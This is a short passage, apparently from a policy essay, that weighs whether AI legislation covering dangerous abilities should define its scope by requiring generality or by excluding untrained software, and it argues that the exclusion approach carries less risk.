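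Either a generality requirement or an exclusion for software that nobody trained would solve this problem, but they would cover different products. A law with the exclusion would still cover a model trained only to break into computers, which might be as dangerous as the new large model, but a law that required generality would not. A hand-written program that matched a language model across many tasks would be covered under the generality requirement but not under the exclusion. Since specialised trained models already exist and such a program does not, a legislature that lists dangerous abilities currently risks more by requiring generality than by excluding untrained software.
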